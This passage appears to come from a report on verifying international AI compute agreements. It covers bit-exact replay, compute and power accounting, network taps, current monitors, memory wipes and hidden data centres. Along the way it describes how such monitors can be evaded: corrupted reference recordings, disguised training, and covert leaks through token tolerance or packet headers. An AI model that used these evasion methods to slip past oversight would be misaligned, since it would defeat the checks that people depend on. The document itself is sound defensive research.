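Cankaya tried to remove the tolerance by showing that an auditor with the right information can reproduce every bit. The experiments used ordinary, unmodified serving software on rented NVIDIA chips, without the settings that force repeatable results. They covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, with weights stored in 4-bit to 16-bit formats, and most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical numbers, except with the kernels that use atomic additions.

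In one test, Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products. Each product gave the same results all ten times. Results also matched between two versions of the A100 chip, and among two versions of the H100 and the H200, which uses the same arithmetic circuits as the H100. They differed only between products with different circuits. The verifier therefore needs chips of the same design as the prover's, but not the prover's own chips. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for its chips, from version 11.8 to 12.1 also changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, while a smaller update from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100.

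From these results Cankaya derived five facts that the prover has to record:

| Fact | How often it changes |
|---|---|
| The exact model of chip | When the company replaces hardware |
| The exact weights, in the format that the service uses | With each update of the model |
| How the company spreads the model over several chips, for prefill and for decode | Seldom |
| The versions of all software, including custom kernels | With each software update |
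| The batch size in each forward pass | Constantly |

Only the batch size has to be logged continuously, as one whole number per pass. If the company in the example sends ten million 600-token replies a day in batches of 64, its chips make about 94 million decode passes. At two bytes per pass, the day's record takes up less than 200 megabytes.

Exact agreement also lets the company log hashes of the model's internal numbers. For a long text, it can hash the last layer's numbers at the last token, which depend on nearly all the earlier calculation. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares hashes, which match only if every bit of the numbers agrees.

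The five facts may not be quite enough. Cankaya notes that some servers mix prefill and decode in the same pass, and these would also have to record the stage and length of each request. The list also omits the reuse of stored results. An auditor would want a record of this reuse, because only 3 of 14 comparisons matched in tests by Qin and colleagues when vLLM reused stored results with the Llama model.

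An exact match is strong evidence that the logged model and software produce the logged reply, but it does not show that the software is harmless. One unsolved problem Baker and colleagues list is how to detect code and data designed to pass a replay while breaking the rules. They propose running replays on small clusters that both sides can guard, because the verifier's machines must hold the model and the users' requests.

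### Replaying without the same chips

A verifier who cannot buy the prover's chips, or does not trust them, may have to replay the work on a different chip design and again allow for some difference between the recorded and replayed results. When Cankaya replayed results from an A100 on an H100, some false claims were still detectable. Misreporting which of two compression methods the prover had used produced a difference about 27 times as large as the one caused by changing chips. But the difference from misreporting the batch size was no larger than the one caused by changing chips, so the verifier could not have detected it.

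Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of the GPU. The emulator builds on research into the chips' undocumented arithmetic. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) fed the chips inputs chosen to reveal how they round, wrote a software model of that behaviour, and compared the two on ten million random values, repeating the process until every bit agreed. For functions such as exponentials, which NVIDIA's circuits only approximate, Cankaya ran every possible input through the chip and stored the outputs.

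The emulator's test case was a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Each of its 36 layers has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

| Part of the model | Chips | Length of text | Numbers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block | A100, L40, L40S and H100 | Up to 8,000 tokens | None, with one exception |
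| One attention block | A100 | 4,000 tokens | None out of 71 million |
| The whole model | A100 | 32 and 250 tokens | None |

The exception arose from NVIDIA's standard kernel library, which selects a kernel according to the size of the job. Cankaya catalogued these selections, but for texts of 100 tokens on the H100, the library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator did not cover, and 37.9% of the numbers in one step did not match. The library used such kernels only for texts shorter than about 250 tokens.

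These results are impressive, but they come from a small model. The only test of a complete forward pass used short texts on one kind of chip and processed each text in a single pass, as in prefill. Most leading models also use a different design, the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. Cankaya replayed several such models exactly on real chips, with texts of about 120,000 tokens, but did not emulate any. Cankaya concluded from one model's code that emulating it would require no new kinds of arithmetic. Qin and colleagues note that in designs where each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, the other requests in the batch can affect which experts a token reaches. The auditor would then need to know the contents of those requests as well as their number.

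The emulator covers only NVIDIA chips. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* extends the modelling of arithmetic circuits to AMD chips, but nobody has yet built a full emulator on it. The study also excludes training, whose backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, uses atomic additions more often. Developers can replace these additions, as described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's technical report on its model. But AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* identifies two parts of the backward pass that still prevent exact repetition in the software for training that model on AMD chips.

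### What replay costs the auditor

Cankaya estimates the cost of replaying 3,200 records, the sample size used earlier. A model performs about two operations per token for each active weight, meaning each weight that the token passes through. With 100 billion active weights and 6,000 tokens per record, which was the average on the model marketplace OpenRouter in late 2025, the total is

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

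A verifier with suitable GPUs could do this easily. The emulator would need to run about 44 trillion operations a second to finish the work in a day. A large server processor peaks at 27 trillion, so three running at 60% of peak speed would be enough.

Cankaya also estimates that a pessimistic case, with 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 275 processors. That assumes the processors run at their peak. At the same 60%, it would need about 460. Cankaya says both estimates should probably be multiplied by at least ten, because imitating the chip's order of addition is slow. Multiplying by ten gives a range of about 30 to 4,600 processors. The higher figure may still be too low, because the formula omits a part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. A regulator could afford the low end of that range, and a government could afford all of it.

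The estimate assumes 50 batches of 64 requests. Taking each of the 3,200 records from a different batch would be safer, but on real GPUs it would take 64 times as many decode passes, because the chips have to run every pass at the recorded batch size. An emulator should avoid most of this extra work for models in which only the number of other requests matters, since it can follow a single request and ignore the contents of the rest.

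### What exact results cost the company

The company could make its outputs easier for the auditor to reproduce by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Estimates of how much this slows a service vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | One batch-invariant kernel for multiplying matrices, against NVIDIA's library | About 20% slower |
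| Thinking Machines | A whole server producing 1,000 replies | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | A full set of kernels for the developer's own model | "Minimal" overhead, with no figure |

Cankaya cites the 20% as a loss of throughput, the amount of work a service completes in a given time, but in the original source the figure applies only to matrix multiplication. In the Thinking Machines test, the whole server lost 38% of its throughput. Before the company improved one kernel, the test took 55 seconds, which meant a throughput loss of more than half.

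Later measurements showed larger slowdowns. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the Thinking Machines kernel up to 63% slower than NVIDIA's library on matrices from a Llama model. They also tested SGLang, another serving program, which produced 931 tokens a second with eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed repeatable results, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

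Much of this loss seems to come from kernels that engineers have not yet tuned. Thinking Machines said it had made little effort to optimize its own kernel, and Gond and colleagues observe that the kernel did not use newer features of the chip. But a fixed order of addition also rules out some shortcuts, such as splitting one long sum among many cores when the batch is small. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to recover most of that speed, using one kernel that processes each text on a single group of cores and another that spreads a text over several groups but adds in the same order. It calls the remaining slowdown in decode "negligible". This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without a published figure. Other companies would also have to do similar work for their own models and chips.

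The special modes that vLLM and SGLang offer for repeatable results do not guarantee exact matches. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations of each. With Llama, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With a Gemma model of 4 billion weights, all four produced mismatches when the researchers varied the batch, the chunks, the stage or the reuse of stored text. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used software to prove that its design preserves the results. Vosti writes replies 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special mode but is still slower than ordinary vLLM. So far it runs only on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

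Gond and colleagues propose a compromise in which the server generates replies with fast, ordinary kernels, replays them in short stretches of fixed size, and redoes any stretch that does not match. Only requests that need repeatable results require this extra work. This suits a developer who needs to repeat a few tests, but it helps less in an audit because the auditor picks the sample afterwards, so every reply has to be ready for checking.

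Recording the batch size avoids the problem. The company keeps its fast kernels and logs one number per pass, and the verifier does the extra work of recreating the conditions. A company that already has batch-invariant kernels gains little from this, but for one without them, logging is a much smaller burden than giving up a third or more of its throughput.

### When identical results hide the batch size

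Batch-invariant kernels make replay easier, but they also remove evidence. Suppose the company declares a batch of 60 requests when its chips were processing 64. With ordinary kernels, a replay with 60 may give different numbers, and the auditor would then know that something else was running, but batch-invariant kernels give the same numbers either way. Cankaya therefore suggests that the company could be required to use kernels whose results depend on whatever the auditor needs to check.

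Even with ordinary kernels, outputs give only patchy evidence of batch size. In Cankaya's experiments, batch size stopped affecting prefill once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average OpenRouter prompt of about 5,400. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results, though less often with longer texts. The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the results. A match can therefore indicate roughly how many requests shared a pass, but not which ones, and an auditor has to replay all the declared requests to check whether they account for the whole batch.

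Developers are also adopting batch-invariant kernels for reasons unrelated to audits. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that they make faults easier to trace and keep a model's behaviour consistent between training and use. Thinking Machines found that exactly matching behaviour in training and use made one kind of training more stable. If these kernels become standard, auditors will have to look for undeclared requests in other evidence, such as the traffic entering and leaving the cluster or computing time that the declared work doesn't account for.

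## Whether any computation went undeclared

Even if every replay matches and the auditor accepts that M produced all the replies in the company's log, the replays can't confirm the company's other claim, that nothing else ran. A log is complete for a given cluster and period if it accounts for everything the chips did, including tests, maintenance, failed jobs and idle time. Idle time is included because logging an hour as idle is also a claim, and a false entry could hide a good deal of work.

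Checking that the log is complete is harder than checking the work it declares, because undeclared work leaves no entries to sample or replay. The auditor has to look instead at what any computation needs. Computation takes chip time, electricity and memory, and its results are of little use to the prover until they leave the building. Each of these gives the auditor a separate way to put an upper limit on how much undeclared work could have been done.

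### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting starts with the most that the cluster could have done, which is the number of chips times the hours they ran times their speed. Suppose the company's 10,000 chips are A100s, an older NVIDIA model with a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Their capacity for one day is

10,000 × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ operations.

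Suppose also that the declared replies took 8.1 × 10²² operations, or 30% of peak capacity. Hidden work could not have used all of the other 70%, because no real service runs at peak speed, as chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If the declared work used a share *d* of peak capacity and could run at a share *e* of peak speed, it occupied the chips for *d*/*e* of the day and left 1 − *d*/*e* free.

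| Speed the declared work could reach, as a share of peak | Chip time left over | Equivalent in chips running all day |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 6% | 625 |
| 36% | 17% | 1,667 |
| 40% | 25% | 2,500 |

The auditor has to assume the highest speed it can't rule out. If the company says its software reaches 32% of peak but a good engineer might get it to 40%, the auditor can't rule out hidden work on the scale of 2,500 chips. A dishonest company would have reason to understate its software's speed, and an honest one may not know how fast its software could run.

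How much this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. For a time, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 2,500 A100s would take about ten years to reach that threshold, so the uncertainty at this one site is harmless under such a rule. A hundred sites with the same uncertainty would take about five weeks if they could work together. For a rule that forbids answering certain requests, the uncertainty matters even at one site, because 2,500 chips are more than enough to answer such requests continuously.

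The auditor could narrow the range by timing a replay of part of the log on the same model of chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests simulating how fully the declared work would occupy the chips' processors and memory, then comparing this with what the cluster produced. Cankaya mentions ongoing work on this but cites no results.

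A verifier can also test how busy a chip is by giving it timed tasks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes four kinds: work that many processors can share, work that has to run step by step, matrix multiplication, and reading the chip's own memory. The response times give statistical hints about what else the chip is doing, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's firmware or the manufacturer's counters. But the tasks run on the prover's own hardware, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* counts as a weakness of such schemes.

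### What an electricity meter can exclude

A power meter outside the prover's control measures energy use, which the prover can't change by altering its records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much computation could still be hidden from such a meter. The verifier has no grounds for suspicion as long as the declared work could account for all the metered energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. If the declared work used less energy than it could have, hidden work could use the difference.

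Let *D* be the number of declared operations, *a* and *b* the least and most energy that one of them can take, *E* the uncertainty about the energy for everything else, such as idling and cooling, and *c* the least energy that a hidden operation can take. The energy reading then allows at most

[(*b* − *a*) × *D* + *E*] / *c*

hidden operations. Measurements on A100s put *a* at 1.10 and *b* at 2.19 trillionths of a joule for 16-bit work, and *c* at 0.51 for the cheapest 8-bit work. The power for everything else was uncertain by 41.2 watts. If the declared work fills 42% of a chip's capacity, the hidden work could be as large as

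0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 1.16

times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. Hidden work must also fit into the free time, but because an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast, the free 58% has room for 1.16 as well. This is the worst case. It assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. In a test on real hardware, hidden work worth 0.41 of capacity drew no more energy than an honest run, so the true limit for an A100 lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

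The figure falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic model computations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
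| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little as a cold one | 0.059 |

The limit falls to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the prover's chips, and no method of finding this out is ready for use. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. Even 0.059 would be equivalent to 590 chips in the company's cluster, if results from single chips carried over to a whole site. The researchers leave open whether they do, and they took their readings from the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter.

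### Recording what enters and leaves

If the auditor can't rule out hidden work directly, it can try to make the results useless by preventing them from leaving. Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device to do this. The device sits just behind the gateway that decrypts customers' requests, and all traffic between the chips and the outside world has to pass through it.

The device hashes the contents of the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, so that the verifier can later demand a replay of random samples. A prover that sent out the results of undeclared work would have to claim that declared work produced them, and a replay would show that the claim was false.

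Replays can't check everything in the traffic, however. Each packet of data has a header with addresses and bookkeeping, and some of the values in it are arbitrary. For instance, a connection can start counting its data from almost any number, so a prover who chooses that number could encode a message in it. The device therefore overwrites these arbitrary values. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the prover can't send messages through their timing.

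The new values have to be unpredictable, because outsiders who could guess them might hijack a connection. But if either side chose them alone, that side could hide messages in them. The prover and the verifier therefore produce them together, using what cryptographers call a coin flip. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

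A device like this would normally need a processor that both sides trust, and nobody knows how to make one for rival states. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey concluding that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They also report that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

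The design relies on optical splitters instead. A splitter is a passive piece of glass that copies the light in one fibre into a second one, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own data and confirms that nothing else went out. The prover also controls a component that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's equipment uses that timing to send signals. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this component has not altered the hashes.

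If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify that token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing ten tokens together would prevent this, as would hashing a hundred packets at a time.

### What the taps cost and what gets past them

The prover has to store its traffic for as long as the agreement requires. For a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Disks for this would cost about €22.5 million, or €225 per chip, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The disk price excludes the servers and staff needed to run the storage, but the volume estimates are deliberately pessimistic, based on one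 packet per token and no compression. Evening out the timing of packets would also delay replies by between a hundredth and a tenth of a second.

Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Their own software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, a tiny fraction of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. However, others have built traffic-cleaning equipment that keeps up with such links.

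The largest remaining leak is the tolerance in inexact replays. A prover could use it to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, based on the results of Rinberg and colleagues. At a fully occupied site with 200,000 chips, this is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Bit-exact replay would eliminate most of this leak. A prover could also send perhaps a thousand bits a day by faking hardware failures.

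The scheme also assumes that data can leave the building only through the device. Guards and sensors would have to watch for radio signals, sound and signals on the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That would adequately protect a large model, since a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit a second, but it wouldn't protect a password, which would leak in less than a second.

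Above all, a state could still do forbidden work inside a monitored cluster, because taps at the boundary only stop the results from leaving. It could train a model there, keep the weights on the cluster, and start using them on the day it expelled the inspectors. Taps on the links between the chips would record more of the work, but those links are far faster than the ones at the boundary, and the intermediate numbers they carry mean little without the prover's records.

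### Recognizing declared work by its electric current

A detailed recording of a chip's current contains more information than its total energy use, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a verifier could learn the patterns of declared work and treat everything else as suspicious. With this approach, the verifier doesn't have to guess what a cheat might run.

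Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the declared work and used it to score the recording in five-second windows. The monitor raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work.

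The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under each of the five disguises. In a continuous test on a separate day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary replies. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding the 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but almost all of those hours were idle. The test day included less than half an hour of decode, so the true false-alarm rate during decode could be as high as six an hour. If each of the company's 10,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would need a way to combine evidence from many chips before investigating anything.

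An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike what was declared. Test programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, so the company would have to declare and record any such work too. When the reference came from a single recording session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, because one session didn't capture the normal variation between days.

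### How a monitor can fail silently

The verifier has to make its reference recordings on the prover's own chips, and the prover could run forbidden work during the recording. In Kimpson's tests, a corrupted reference made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would conclude that all was well. In one test, adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds in all) to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold was enough to make one kind of hidden training invisible to the monitor.

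An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the model on normal activity, but kept it in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. When idle time was missing from both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Both monitors would be useless, but the verifier would notice the second failure.

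To find silent failures, the verifier can occasionally run known training on the chip and check whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the monitor with the honest mistake, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. It would not have exposed the monitor with the corrupted threshold, which still flagged undisguised training almost every time. The test has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about. Inspectors also have to witness the original recordings.

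Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. A company that serves many models would have to record all of them. Hidden training was also fairly easy to detect. If the company used M to answer customers it had left out of the log, the current would presumably look the same as it does for declared work. The taps would detect this, because the extra replies would have to leave the building.

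A single power meter for the whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two meter readings a second. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, that disguise also increased the computation needed by 93% to 267%. All the power readings were simulated, so the method still needs to be tested at a real site.

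### Proving that memory is empty

Training builds on earlier results, so a secret run has to store its weights from one day to the next. If the verifier could make the prover erase everything at regular intervals and let only declared files back in through the taps, a long run would lose its progress each time.

The verifier can't simply ask the machine whether its memory is empty. The solution is to fill the memory with data that the verifier can check. Once every location holds this data, there is no room for anything else. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing the method, known as proof of secure erasure, and samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes the results:

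1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The machine expands the seed into a long series of values, each calculated from earlier ones, until they fill its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

The time limit prevents the machine from discarding a value and recalculating it on request. Amodo's server processor could calculate about 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed. Amodo therefore arranged the values so that recalculating a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

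Amodo estimates from tests on a server with H200 chips that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes if it had no disks. Disks are the main obstacle. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160, and filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might help, as might a building in which the disks are separate from the chips.

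Some memory can't be wiped because the machine needs it to run the wiping program. Amodo expects to get this below one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) with a stripped-down operating system. That is far too little for a large model, but if the limit applies to each machine, a thousand machines could together hold about a terabyte, which might be enough. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

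All connected machines have to be wiped at the same time, or a prover could move its data from one to another. In principle, the verifier could tell from the response time whether an answer came from a machine's own memory. Cankaya puts a local read at about 100 billionths of a second and a trip to another machine at one or two millionths. But as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated such a measurement over a data-centre network, and Amodo's one-millisecond limit is much too long to distinguish the two.

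### Combining the methods

| Method | Added running cost | What the verifier learns | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the boundary | Storage, and a slight delay to replies | Hashes, and the amount and timing of traffic | Work whose results are tiny or stay inside |
| Current probes | No slowdown of the chips, but staff to make recordings and investigate alarms | When each chip's activity changes, and possibly details of the model | Undeclared work that resembles declared work |
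| Memory wipes | 43 minutes of lost time per wipe without disks; about a day with them | How much memory the machines have | Anything the prover starts and finishes between wipes |

The probes are the most intrusive of the three. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which outsiders worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a GPU. A detailed recording of the current might be similarly revealing, but a meter for the whole building should expose much less.

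Cankaya thinks verification should add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The disks for the taps would meet the stricter target. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the cluster's time if done daily and about 0.4% if done weekly. A weekly wipe that included the disks would take up about 14%, so the case for wiping depends heavily on moving disks away from the chips.

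The three methods reinforce one another against secret training. The prover would have to disguise the current, preserve its progress through every wipe and eventually get the weights past the taps, and a covert adversary would risk being caught at each stage. Nobody has yet tried the three together on a working cluster. They also offer little protection against a short job whose result fits in a sentence. For that, the auditor has to rely on accounting for chip time, which is imprecise because the speed of the computation is uncertain.

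### Hidden data centres

All these methods require access to the building. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large clusters are hard to conceal because frontier AI needs a lot of physical equipment, usually in big data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. Coverage is still poor even for sites nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the data centres in its public collection held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

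The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing power could stay hidden under Plan A, its proposal for an AI agreement between the United States and China. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the agreement. Assuming competent American enforcement, it gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. These figures are forecasts about an agreement that doesn't exist. According to a note in the discussion of the forecast, the median also doesn't yet account for detection, which seems inconsistent with how the range is defined.

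Even so, the amount is large. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 1.5 million of them could work on a single training run at 40% of peak, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Chips scattered over many secret sites would be much slower, but they could run for months.

Hidden chips also limit how much a verifier gains from stricter checks at known sites. For example, a state's declared sites might hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and its hidden sites another 0.5%.

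| Share of the declared sites' capacity that could do undeclared work | Total available for undeclared work, as a share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.52% |
| 0.01% | 0.502% |

Tightening the checks from 10% to 1% removes most of the problem. The next tenfold improvement removes about a quarter of what is left, and the one after that almost nothing. At that stage, the verifier would do better to spend its money on tracking chips and searching for secret sites. If the hidden share were only 0.1%, it would be worth tightening the checks further before doing so.

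This reasoning applies to agreements that limit what a state does as a whole. The company in the example claimed only that nothing else ran on one cluster, and a customer or regulator who cares about that cluster benefits fully from every improvement in the checks there.

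## Whether a declared workload is inference or training

Even a correct and complete log may not show whether the prover broke a rule. Suppose a log entry records that a program ran for six hours on 2,000 chips and wrote a large file. A replay produces the same file, and the chip time and traffic are consistent with the entry. The replay would match even if the program was training a forbidden model. Determining what the program was doing falls under subgoal 1B, the properties of declared work. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside the scope of their network tap design, which provides only the raw evidence for solving it.

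The question matters most for proposals that would restrict training new models but let companies keep serving existing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes such an agreement, in which inspectors would check that declared chips do only permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and no large-scale training. Under it, the company in the example could keep serving M to customers but couldn't train M's successor.

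### What each does to the weights

Training changes a model's weights, while inference uses them unchanged. In a typical training step, the chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and work backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight. The chips then apply the adjustments and start the next step with the new weights. Training on a token takes about six operations per active weight, compared with two for running inference on it.

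Training and inference usually look different from outside. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for many days, which a cloud provider could easily notice in a customer's account. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work between states, because a state is in effect the only customer and can divide a large job into small ones that don't look suspicious. They also doubt that monitoring the traffic inside a server would help much, since both training and inference run faster when neighbouring chips share a model.

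Electricity use has a similar weakness. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, inference showed more power than training in the frequency band where they looked for training's regular beat. Inference had no steady beat, though, because its batch changes at every step, and its signal stood out from the background about a tenth as clearly as training's. These signs help a verifier recognize training as developers normally do it, but a verifier who expects developers to disguise it needs a rule about the computation itself.

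### Practice data, long reasoning and adaptation during use

Defining training as a change to the weights works well except when inference produces the data for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that most of this work is generating and scoring attempts, which is inference. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, raises the same difficulty. The site that generates the data changes no weights, so its log would correctly show only inference.

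An agreement could treat generating data as training when that is its purpose, but the computation doesn't reveal the purpose. A thousand worked solutions to mathematics problems might be meant for a customer or for training M's successor. The verifier would have to track where the data goes or limit how much a rule-breaker could gain from it. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open research questions, asks for better ways to bound the gains from distillation.

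Screening the content of requests would help in some cases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers running classifiers on all prompts, tool use and outputs to detect forbidden AI research. Many companies already screen for prohibited uses, so adding a category would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence only if nearly all the relevant clusters used it.

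Long reasoning is inference, because the model's weights stay the same however long it works on a problem. But models often solve harder problems when they reason for longer, and a ban on training wouldn't prevent that. Parties worried about this improvement would need a separate limit on the computation spent on each request.

Some forms of adaptation during use are inference and others are training. An agent that saves notes as text and reads them the next day is doing inference, even if the notes make it more capable. A provider may also give one customer an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a shared model. Using the adapter is inference, but making it is small-scale training. Some experimental methods adjust the weights while the model works on a request, which is training by the definition even though the changes are discarded afterwards.

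The parties could deal with these cases by setting a threshold for size and persistence. For example, they might restrict a computation only if it creates more than a gigabyte of new weights that later computations can use, which would allow a 10-megabyte adapter. The rule should count all changes since the last approved version, because many small adaptations could add up to a new model.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals are too coarse to reveal covert development. Knowing how many operations went into training a model, or what share of a site's computing was inference, would not be enough, so the verifier needs evidence about individual workloads.

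### Why no checker can classify every program

Even if the verifier can read the prover's code, no software can correctly label every possible program as inference or training. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

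If a perfect checker for training existed, it could determine whether any given program Q finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs Q and then trains a model, since that program trains a model only if Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may appear to, because a verifier doesn't have to classify every program and can refuse any that it doesn't recognize as inference. It will sometimes refuse legitimate work as a result, and proposals differ mainly in how they limit this drawback.

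One approach is to keep a list of approved models and inference software, as in the AI Futures Project's verification proposal for Plan A. The verifier compares hashes and replays samples to confirm that the prover ran only what is on the list. Experts have to classify a program only when it is added to the list or updated. But a company that updated its software weekly would need about fifty approvals a year, and the experts would see code that the company wants to keep secret.

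The parties could instead restrict the language in which the prover writes its programs. StableHLO, for example, describes a machine-learning computation as a graph of operations. If the parties allow only graphs of limited depth, no program can run indefinitely, and a checker can follow every number from input to output. The prover could then improve its software without asking permission each time. However, a developer can also write a single training step as such a graph, so the checker would have to track everything the program stores for later use, whatever the prover calls it.

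### Limiting what each computation takes in, puts out and consumes

Another approach limits the program's size instead of classifying it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a property of workloads, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. Requests to a model are largely independent of one another, and each needs the fixed weights and modest amounts of text and computation. In training, every step depends on the results of earlier steps.

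In outline, the prover commits to its weights and code, then divides its traffic into pairs, each consisting of an input and the output calculated from it. The workload is compartmentalized if every pair meets three limits:

- The input is no larger than *I* bytes.
- The output is no larger than *O* bytes.
- The committed program can calculate the output from the input and the committed weights in at most *C* operations.

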